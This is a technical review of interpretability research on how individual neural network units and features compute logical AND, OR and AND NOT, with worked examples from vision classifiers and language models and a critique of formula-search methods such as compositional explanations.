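The group tested its curve detectors much more thoroughly, including with partial evidence. One detector has an average pre-activation of about −200 and is active in about 11% of cases. Clear curves at the right angle activate it strongly, and flatter or slightly rotated curves activate it weakly. Straight lines tend to leave it near zero, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from its preferred angle produce the lowest values. The response increases gradually as the match improves, so "all parts of the curve are present" describes it poorly.

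In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built an artificial version of the circuit, setting its weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The artificial units approximated the natural ones on synthetic curves with a range of radii and angles. Olah says the reconstruction covered hundreds of units over five layers. This is much stronger evidence than a labelled diagram, because a serious mistake in the account would probably have changed the responses. However, it supports only the account of curves, not the logic of the car or dog-head circuits.

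Measuring a unit's bias helps tell AND from OR only if the strengths of its inputs are also known. Even in the small networks of Adler and colleagues, the biases of AND units tended to be somewhat smaller than the theory predicted.

### What later studies confirmed and corrected

Later work mainly corrects the account of which features are a gate's inputs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to find features in the same network. They split one unit, which responded to boundaries and most strongly to those with fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. They also found curve detectors that no single unit represented. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) argues that polysemantic units limited the original analysis in the later layers. It removes one feature's activity and looks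 for the feature in the next layer that changes most. This method produced a new chain of dog features, which leads to detectors for fluffy white fur and for legs. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, automated the search for connected units in ResNet50 and other classifiers, using both the units' influence on each other and the similarity of what they detect. Such methods can find a gate's inputs, but a connection between two features alone does not show whether the later one needs the earlier one.

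*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) gives evidence for unioning over cases in another architecture, where each block adds its input to the output of its own layers and then applies a ReLU. In some channels (a channel is one feature's unit repeated across the image), the block's input detects a small version of a feature and its layers detect a larger version. The block's output is ReLU(small + large), which has the same form as an OR unit with a bias of 0.

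To find such channels, Longon generated one image for the small version and one for the large version. A channel passed if the output responded to both, with the responses differing by less than a factor of 1.5, and if enlarging the small image raised the response of the block's own layers. About 18% of the channels passed in each of two blocks, 23 in one and 46 in the other. Longon then fixed these channels at their average values and enlarged the test images by different amounts. Accuracy consistently fell slightly more than when Longon fixed randomly chosen channels, even after allowing for the difference on normal images. Longon calls the findings tentative. An AND is unlikely because each version activates the output on its own, but the images did not test both versions together.

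Spatial conjunctions also appear in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a detector for the bottom of the image that combines with an object detector to form a detector for background at the bottom. In this example position is a separate feature, whereas in a convolutional network it determines which weight applies. "Combine" is again ambiguous, since the result could be "bottom and object" or "bottom but not object".

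*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also suggests that the inputs left off the list can matter a great deal. It describes an experiment that removes every feature outside an identified circuit. The circuit alone did no better than a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3–4% of the other features brought the output almost back to normal, but only if the identified circuit was there too. The circuit was necessary but not sufficient, much like the car unit's three largest weights.

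Removing parts of the input directly tests the response to partial evidence. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) describes a method that masks different combinations of image patches and fits ANDs and ORs to the network's output. The fitted logic describes the whole network's response to one image, not a single unit's. An equivalent test for a car unit would record its pre-activation under all eight combinations of masked and unmasked windows, wheels and body.

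## Reading AND and OR features in language models

The car unit in InceptionV1 takes its inputs from other units, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Units in a language model instead read from a long vector called the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one such vector at each token's position. Attention layers move information between positions. The units are in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which read the vector at one position and add their output back to it. Because every layer writes to the same coordinates, a gate's inputs are directions in this vector.

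### From coordinates to features

If w is the list of a unit's weights, one for each coordinate, and the vector is the sum f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …, the unit's pre-activation is

z = f₁(w·φ₁) + f₂(w·φ₂) + … + b

where w·φₖ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This number is the unit's effective weight on feature k, and the inequalities for AND and OR apply to it unchanged. But nobody can calculate it without first estimating φₖ.

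A sparse autoencoder estimates such directions by learning to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature, and its coefficient in the sum is the feature's strength on the input that produced the vector.

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units, also called features, replace the layer's own units, so researchers can study the connections between features.

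A transcoder feature is a weighted sum with a threshold, so the arithmetic of a single gate applies to it directly. However, a transcoder only approximates the model's MLP layers, so the model itself may not compute the same gate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. The largest had about 235 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, replacing the MLP layers with transcoder features preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

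### Gated units as soft ANDs

Many language models also use a smooth curve instead of ReLU. A common choice is GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU is close to ReLU when z is far from zero, but it is slightly below zero when z is negative.

Recent open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen go further and use gated units. A gated unit computes two weighted sums of the same vector, a gate sum g and an up sum u, and outputs σ(g) × u, where σ is GELU or a similar curve. If the gate sum reads x₁ and the up sum reads x₂, the three kinds of unit compare as follows:

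| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | GELU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | GELU(x₁) × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

The gated unit can compute AND without a bias because the product is zero whenever either sum is zero. It also gives the correct output for the last two rows, whereas no single ReLU unit can do so for all six.

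The unit computes a soft AND, because its output grows gradually with both sums. One strong feature can make up for a weak one. For example, strengths of 5 and 0.2 give an output of about 1, which is more than the output for two features at normal strength. The output is also nonzero whenever both sums are nonzero, even if one of the features is absent. If each sum is x₁ + x₂, the outputs on the four rows of the truth table are 0, 0.84, 0.84 and 3.9, so the unit computes an OR.

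When the up sum is negative, the output is negative too. If the up sum is x₂ − x₃, the unit outputs a positive number for "x₁ and x₂" and a negative number for "x₁ and x₃". It therefore computes two ANDs, which push the residual stream in opposite directions.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) split every gated unit by the sign of its output and treated the halves as separate features. Strong outputs usually came with a positive gate sum, and positive and negative outputs were about equally common. When the gate sum g and the up sum u are similar in size, the positive half is most sensitive to the direction w_up + w_gate and the negative half to w_up − w_gate. These directions help identify what each half detects, but they don't separate the gate's contribution from the up sum's. For example, g = 2 with u = 0 and g = 1 with u = 1 both total 2,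 but the outputs are 0 and 0.84.

Many transcoder features matched one of these half-units in both their input and output directions. In a layer two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Matches were much rarer in early layers, which combine tokens into phrases and names. The transcoder represents each matching feature as a sum with a threshold, but the unit itself multiplies. In late layers, it is therefore worth checking a proposed gate against the unit's own two sets of weights.

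### A token in a given context

A token-in-context feature is active on a token only in certain contexts, such as on "security" after "social". The simplest cases are two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them, using a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each data set had 1,600 examples with the full phrase, 800 with only the second word, and 800 with only the first. An OR unit would do badly on the incomplete examples because it would activate on either word alone.

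On average, ordinary units ranked a real example above an incomplete one 98.8% of the time. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the web text that activated each selected unit most strongly almost never contained the phrase. The corresponding transcoder features were active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A unit can separate "social security" from its two incomplete versions and still respond more strongly to something unrelated, so a good score on a short list of alternatives does not show that the unit detects the phrase.

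The 75.6% also depends on the choice of transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, features from a standard transcoder passed the same kind of check for only 2.6% of phrases, and features from a variant trained at several sizes at once passed for 21.7%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the models really represent the phrases that transcoders find. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were ones that matched single units.

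### One pair of final digits

Researchers can record a feature's whole truth table by testing it on two-digit addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If it matched this description exactly, it would be active on 200 of the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature because it holds one entry of the addition table.

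Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. Suppose that a feature for "the sum is 5" read both digits directly. Each digit would add its own contribution to the pre-activation, so

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is the contradiction that stops one unit from computing "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". The model has to detect pairs of digits first and unite them afterwards.

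The same argument applies to the 6-and-9 feature, since it is active for the digits in either order. If it took the digits as direct inputs, it would also be active for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step, a feature for adding any number that ends in 9.

Ameisen and colleagues then intervened on the prompt 36 + 59. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the 6-and-9 features weakened and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. The features for the approximate size of the sum hardly changed. When they reversed the features for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so they advise against reading too much into the exact digits.

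The 6-and-9 feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In one example, the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can work out by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with a 9-and-9 feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The plots show when the feature is active, and this swap is good evidence that the model uses it.

Even so, the researchers had misread some of these features when they had only examples of ordinary text. Because a 5 tended to follow, they mistook one 6-and-9 feature, which computes a single AND, for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, which would compute the OR of several ANDs.

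### First name and surname

The best-known attempt to find conjunctions in the units themselves is *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), which studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls the sports of about 1,500 athletes. The model should associate Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without extending the association to a Michael Duncan. This requires an AND of first name and surname, and the simplest candidate is a unit that computes ReLU("Michael" + "Jordan" − 1).

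The third post in the series, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports the search for such units. The team had reduced the task to five MLP layers, which received the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector and identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names. Their first hypothesis was that many units each compute an AND of the two names in one step, and together write out everything the model knows about the person. Several predictions of this hypothesis failed:

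- The five layers should work independently of each other. But replacing the signal between two layers with its average value lowered performance significantly, especially for signals from the first of the five.
- The same units should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing single units were almost uncorrelated between facts. The one moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers are both years.
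- Each unit should compute the AND with its own activation function. The team measured the interaction contrast, which they call non-linear excess, and compared the part due to the unit's GELU with the total. The median share was only 23%, so most of the interaction was already present in the unit's input.

The team did find one unit that is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But this unit responds to many names rather than to just one, and also to unrelated text, such as the "External" in "External Links".

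A second hypothesis was that the early layers turn each full name into its own scrambled code, and later layers look up the sport. If a layer treated first and last names separately, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most layers departed from this by 60–70% of the maximum, so they do combine the names. However, the team could read some information about the sport from the early layers, which rules out a pure scrambling stage. They considered a mixed version plausible but extremely hard to disprove.

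The experiments therefore support the view that the conjunction is spread over several layers, but they did not identify the units that compute it. The team said they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal. Two years later, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. Instead of searching for facts in a trained model, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built MLPs that store chosen facts.

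### Languages, wordings and ranges of numbers

OR features are easier to find than AND features, because each alternative activates them on its own. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in each of the three languages. This required applying the features at six times their natural strength.

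A feature that is active in any of three languages matches OR when one language is present. The prompts did not mix languages, so we don't know whether two together would produce a sum, a capped OR or something else. The feature also may not compute the OR itself. Lindsey and colleagues found that features are mostly specific to one language near the model's first and last layers and more often shared in the middle, so a middle-layer feature could be receiving an OR computed in an earlier layer.

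Sometimes the OR exists only in the researchers' diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tested twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders made the features narrower still. To handle this, the researchers often group related features by hand into a "supernode", which represents their OR. Supernodes are useful for simplifying a diagram, but they aren't evidence that any single unit responds to all the cases.

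In arithmetic, the alternatives are pairs of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", made up of units that each respond to a range or a repeating pattern of operands. Ameisen and colleagues later supported this idea by finding similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for sums near 92. They also found lookup-table features, which connect properties of the inputs to properties of the answer. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from the 6-and-9 feature, the 7-and-8 feature and others like them. Five pairs of digits give a sum ending in 5, and only one can occur in any problem, so this OR can't overshoot.

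Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed that units of this kind matter in another model. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 units with repeating patterns. Removing the contributions of the matching transcoder features reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Feature absorption, an unintended AND NOT

A sparse autoencoder can also produce a gate that we would not expect the model to contain. For example, one of its features might be active on words that start with S, except "short". This feature has the same form as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for "starts with S" and x₂ for "is the word 'short'".

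The cause is the pressure to use few features. Let the model represent "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" along two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. On the word "short", both are present, and the autoencoder can rebuild the vector in two ways:

| Features used | Number active | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One "short" feature that points between the two directions | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

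Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one with a single feature is sparser. The specific feature absorbs the general one, which must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the letter twice. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar feature that is active on US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured absorption in features for the first letters of words, using published autoencoders for Gemma models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The researchers also found a related problem, feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several. For example, a classifier was much better at detecting words that start with L when it could use two features instead of one, so the full category was an OR of the two.

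Absorption is mainly a fault of the estimation method. In the example, the model still represents the letter S on the word "short", and a readout along the original direction would find it. The rate of absorption also varies with the autoencoder's size and sparsity, which researchers choose. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that absorption did not appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training could induce it. A model could still have genuine exceptions, so before attributing an AND NOT to a model, researchers should check whether the general feature is also missing from the original activations.

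### Why an attribution graph does not show the gate

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt. The number on each edge is the source feature's activity multiplied by its weight on the target. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the numbers on the edges into a target feature add up to its pre-activation.

If two edges contribute 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the target computes AND with a threshold of 1 and OR with a threshold of 0.5, like the unit in the first worked example. The edges are the same in both cases because one prompt covers only one row of the truth table.

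Looking up the threshold helps, but a real target has many other edges, and removing one input can change the other inputs. The graph also leaves out inactive features, so it can miss an AND NOT. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, which don't appear in the graph when the suppression works. The graph also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

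Even an answer that depends on two inputs may not involve an AND. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms for recalling a fact add their contributions and reinforce each other on the correct answer. With invented numbers, recalling Michael Jordan's sport could work like this:

| Input | Basketball | Football | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
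| "plays the sport of" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Michael Jordan" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Basketball is clearly ahead only when both inputs are present, even though every number in the last row is a plain sum. Ameisen and colleagues' later graph for this question fits the additive account. It has one path for sports and another for Michael Jordan. Suppressing either path greatly affected the answer but had a smaller effect on the other path.

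Interventions can determine the gate, but the kind of intervention matters. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the sign of a feature's activity instead of setting it to zero. In the example with edges of 0.8 and 0.6, this makes an OR look like an AND:

| Change | Total | Threshold 1 (AND) | Threshold 0.5 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | active | active |
| First input set to zero | 0.6 | inactive | active |
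| Second input set to zero | 0.8 | inactive | active |
| First input reversed | −0.2 | inactive | inactive |
| Second input reversed | 0.2 | inactive | inactive |

Lindsey and colleagues also used negative values when studying how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppressing the features for "Dallas" made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing those for "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. Both groups clearly affect the answer, but the result does not establish that any feature for "Austin" needs both to be active, because the researchers pushed the groups' activity below zero.

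## Describing a unit by searching for a logical formula

Reading a gate from weights requires knowing what the unit's inputs represent. Another method uses only the unit's activity on a large set of labelled examples. It searches for a logical formula over the labels that is true where the unit is active and false elsewhere. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this method as an extension of Network Dissection, which matched each unit with a single label.

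### From activity to a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier that they used to recognise scenes. They needed images with labelled pixels, and chose a set with 1,105 concepts, including scenes such as "bedroom", objects, parts of objects and colours. For each unit, the method takes five steps:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image.
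2. Set a cut-off that only 0.5% of the activations exceed. The pixels above it form the unit's mask.
3. For each concept, take the pixels with that label as the concept's mask.
4. Combine the concept masks pixel by pixel with AND, OR and NOT.
5. Score each combination by its overlap with the unit's mask, and keep the best one.

The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU). If M is the set of pixels in the unit's mask and L is the set of pixels where the formula is true, then

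IoU = (number of pixels in both M and L) / (number of pixels in at least one of them)

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

There are about 12 billion ways to chain three of the 1,105 concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, so Mu and Andreas used a *beam search*. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these by one concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts.

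Here is an example with invented numbers. A unit is active on 5,000 of a million pixels. The label "vineyard" covers 4,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 500 of them. "Orchard" covers another 3,000, with the unit active on 600:

| Formula | Pixels covered | Covered and active | Covered or active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vineyard | 4,000 | 500 | 8,500 | 0.059 |
| vineyard OR orchard | 7,000 | 1,100 | 10,900 | 0.101 |
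| vineyard OR orchard OR toaster | 8,000 | 1,250 | 11,750 | 0.106 |

Adding "orchard" raises the score from 0.059 to 0.101. Adding "toaster" raises it again, although the unit is inactive on 850 of the 1,000 toaster pixels.

### Why a longer formula always looks at least as good

The toaster improves the score because the score was low to begin with. Suppose that a formula has a score of s, and that a new OR term adds h active pixels and e inactive ones. The active pixels were already in the union, so only the inactive ones enlarge it. The score rises if h/e is greater than s, which means that the active share of the new pixels has to exceed

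s/(1 + s)

At a score of 0.059, this share is 5.6%, so an OR term can raise the score even if the unit is inactive on 94% of the pixels that the term adds.

The search can keep the shorter formula if no new term helps, so the best score never falls as the maximum length grows. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) note in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. Rare concepts make this easier, because a concept that appears in only two images may overlap the unit's mask by chance, and a search through a thousand concepts is likely to find some that do.

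A higher score for a longer formula therefore needs a control. One option is to choose the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half. Another is to run the same search, with the same maximum length, after pairing each image's activations with the labels of a different image. The score with the correct labels should clearly exceed the score with the mismatched labels.

In a related control, La Rosa and colleagues searched for formulas in untrained networks. The results were mostly lists of colours and common backgrounds, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which they call *default labels*. When the search returns a default label for a trained unit, it has probably found no specific pattern.

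A description can also be tested on new images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to produce pictures of what a description names, then compared the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. The main score is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph. For output units, whose correct labels are known, the correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random labels scored 0.44 to 0.49. The only formula-search method in the comparison used single concepts. Applying the same test to each term of an OR could expose terms like the toaster.

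### What the formulas look like

In the image network, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas report that this increase of 68% is statistically significant, but their test doesn't correct for the advantage of longer formulas. Individual units give a better idea of what the extra terms add:

| Unit | Best formula with three concepts | IoU with up to 1, 3 and 10 concepts | Mu and Andreas's description |
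|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.127, 0.133 | Fields of plants |
| 22 | river OR bridge OR rope bridge | 0.035, 0.066, 0.080 | Bridges, possibly over water |
| 16 | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.031, 0.064, 0.112 | Gyms, windmills and other things |
| 12 | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape | 0.042, 0.072, 0.085 | Dining rooms, fire escapes and other things |

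IoU scores rise for lists of unrelated things as well as for coherent categories, so they can't distinguish a unit that detects one general property from a polysemantic unit.

Mu and Andreas made that distinction by hand for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

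- For 50 units, the concepts were related in meaning, like the fields of plants.
- For 28 units, the concepts only looked alike. "Cradle OR bus OR fire escape" describes a unit that seems to detect vertical rails, for which the images had no label.
- For 10 units, the formula narrowed a concept with AND NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The rails unit may detect a single feature, which the formula can express only as a list of objects that have it. An OR in the formula therefore need not mean that the network computes an OR.

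The formulas also fit loosely. La Rosa and colleagues found that, at the same cut-off, formulas of up to three concepts covered on average only 15% of a unit's active pixels, and the unit was active on 18% of the pixels its formula covered. Even a formula that looks meaningful may therefore leave out most of what activates the unit.

### Formulas for a language-inference model

Mu and Andreas also examined a model that receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were which words and parts of speech appeared in each sentence and how much the two sentences overlapped. They counted a unit as active whenever its output was above zero.

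Scores were still rising when formulas had more than 30 concepts, but five-concept formulas already showed some simple rules. One unit makes a "contradiction" prediction more likely and responds mainly when "nobody" is in the hypothesis; its formula has an IoU of 0.465. Another responds when "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis.

A third unit has an even higher IoU, 0.586, but Mu and Andreas call its role unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, so it is true of a very large share of ordinary sentence pairs. A formula this broad can score well if the unit is often active. If a unit is active on 60% of examples, a formula that is always true has an IoU of 0.6. Scores are therefore hard to compare between units unless their masks are about the same size, as they are in the image experiment.

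In the image network, predictions tended to be more accurate when units with higher IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language model they tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). Mu and Andreas suggest that a language-model unit that fits a simple word rule well is probably using a shortcut, since the task requires more than spotting words.

### Using a formula to change a prediction

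If a formula describes a unit well, it should help people construct inputs that mislead the network. Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight on some class and a formula that revealed an odd association, then edited inputs by hand:

| Formula or description | Edit | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Water that is not blue | Make the water in a swimming hole blue | Swimming hole to grotto |
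| Clean rooms, but also ice and igloos | Paste an igloo into a corridor | Corridor to clean room |
| "Nobody" in the hypothesis | Change "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | Implied to contradicted |

The premise in the last example is about three women preparing a meal, so it neither implies nor contradicts the edited hypothesis. The blue water also misled several other image networks, which suggests a bias in their shared training data. The igloo misled only the network whose units the researchers had examined.

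Mu and Andreas selected these examples and didn't report an overall success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo worked quite reliably, but pasting a cradle into a street produced "fire escape" less often. Each edit also changes many units at once. The results show that formulas can suggest useful edits, but they don't establish that the chosen unit caused the new prediction or how it combines its inputs.

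### How often beam search misses the best formula

Because beam search discards most formulas early, it may miss the one with the highest score. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, by La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), presents a search that always finds it. For each partial formula, the search calculates the highest score that any extension could reach and a score that some extension is certain to reach. It discards partial formulas whose upper limit is below the best certain score found so far, then explores the rest, starting with the highest upper limit. When no partial formulas are left to explore, the best formula found has the highest possible score.

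La Rosa and Gilpin compared this with beam search on three networks, using 1,198 overlapping concepts and formulas of up to three. The scores below are averages over the units for which the two searches disagreed:

| Network | Units with a suboptimal beam result | IoU, beam search | IoU, guaranteed search | Seconds per unit, plain beam search | Seconds per unit, guaranteed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
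| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 | 5,929 | 5,768 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 | 6,673 | 6,949 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 | 6,556 | 7,699 |

The search with the guarantee takes about as long as a plain beam search, which scores every candidate extension exactly. But it takes roughly 50 times as long as beam searches that first estimate which extensions are worth scoring, which find the same formulas as the plain version in about two minutes per unit. At 5,768 seconds per unit, the guaranteed search would take 34 days on one graphics processor for the 512 units of the ResNet18 layer.

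The best formulas have only slightly higher IoU than the ones beam search finds, but they can differ in meaning. Many of the formulas that beam search missed contain AND or AND NOT. In one case it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with a score of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Because the search had started with "table OR sink", it could apply "white" only to both. Counting ANDs and ORs in beam-search results could therefore give a misleading picture of the layer.

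The guarantee is also limited to formulas that grow by one new concept at a time, which excludes "(A and B) or (C and D)". Sometimes two formulas tie. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These formulas disagree only about ball pits in dining rooms, and no image contained one, so their scores are equal.

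### What the labels can and cannot express

The pixel labels restrict the possible gates more than the search does. Two separate objects rarely occupy the same pixel, so "windows AND wheels" is true almost nowhere, and the search would not return it even for a car unit that needs both. The ANDs it finds usually join different kinds of concept, such as "bed AND bedroom", where the scene label covers the whole image. If no labels overlap, an AND is always empty and an AND NOT removes nothing, so only OR can improve the score. The car unit would also require relations such as "above" and "below", which Mu and Andreas left to later work.

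If a concept has no label, the search returns the nearest substitute, or a list of them, as it did for the vertical rails. Correlated concepts are also hard to tell apart. If pillows almost always appear on beds, the images provide little evidence about which of the two activates the unit. The search picks the label with slightly better overlap, which may depend on how generously someone outlined the pillows.

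In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replace human labels with those of a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a concept from a list the user writes. On scene images that also had human labels, the formulas scored about as well. For the highest activations, their mean IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human labels, but the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others were errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, the two sets of formulas contained different concepts that often appear in the same images, or substitutes for a visual pattern that neither set of labels covered.

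The method is more useful when no suitable human labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to a bird species classifier, using a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts. When they instead used the human-labelled scene images, some units received formulas with "pool table" or "car", which have nothing to do with identifying birds. In a study, 100 participants rated relevance to the task at an average of 4.30 out of 5 with the bird concepts and 1.51 with the scene labels.

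Users can also add a missing concept and repeat the search. One unit in the scene network seemed to detect shop windows, but its formula contained only labels such as "trade name" and "brand name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the formula and the score rose. Repeated additions need the same controls as longer formulas, because each new concept makes the search more likely to fit accidental overlaps.

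### The cut-off can turn an OR into an AND

The method also requires a decision about when a unit counts as active. For a ReLU unit, raising the cut-off by some amount changes the mask in the same way as lowering the bias by that amount. The gate in the formula can therefore change while the unit stays the same. Here is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with two cut-offs:

| x₁, x₂ | Output | Active above 0 | Active above 1.5 |
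|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Formula | | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |

A unit that computes OR may look like an AND unit at its highest activations, because it activates more strongly when several of its features are present together. The language-inference experiment avoids this problem by using a cut-off of zero. The problem remains in the image experiment, where the cut-off of 0.5% can also exclude a feature of the OR that activates the unit only weakly.

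La Rosa and colleagues instead divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula in each. In ResNet18, 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest had default labels, compared with at most 1% of the higher ones. Mean IoU was greatest in the lowest range, at 0.27, and was 0.09 in the highest, so again a good score doesn't indicate a specific pattern. In a layer without ReLU, the default labels were concentrated in the middle range, around zero.

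Above the lowest ranges, the formulas often varied with the strength of the activation. One unit responded to streets in several ranges, and the settings became more specific as the activation increased. Another had formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five ranges, they judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the highest activations. Both figures depend on subjective judgements about which concepts are related.

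La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), reports that removing the lower activations changes the network's predictions about as much as removing the highest ones. A formula for the top 0.5% therefore leaves out activity that affects the predictions.

### When a unit is active and how it becomes active

Even a formula with a perfect score would describe only when the unit is active on a particular set of examples. It would not explain how the unit's inputs produce that activity. At least three mechanisms could lie behind "(water OR river) AND NOT blue":

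- The unit has a positive weight on a water feature and a negative weight on a blue feature.
- It has positive weights on features for green water and brown water, and no weight on blue.
- An earlier unit already detects water that is not blue, and this unit passes its output on.

The first unit computes an AND NOT, the second computes an OR, and the third only repeats the result of an earlier gate. On ordinary photographs, all three could have the same mask and receive the same formula. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or the lack of a formula as proof that it doesn't. To tell the three units apart, a researcher has to examine the weights or run an experiment that changes each input separately.

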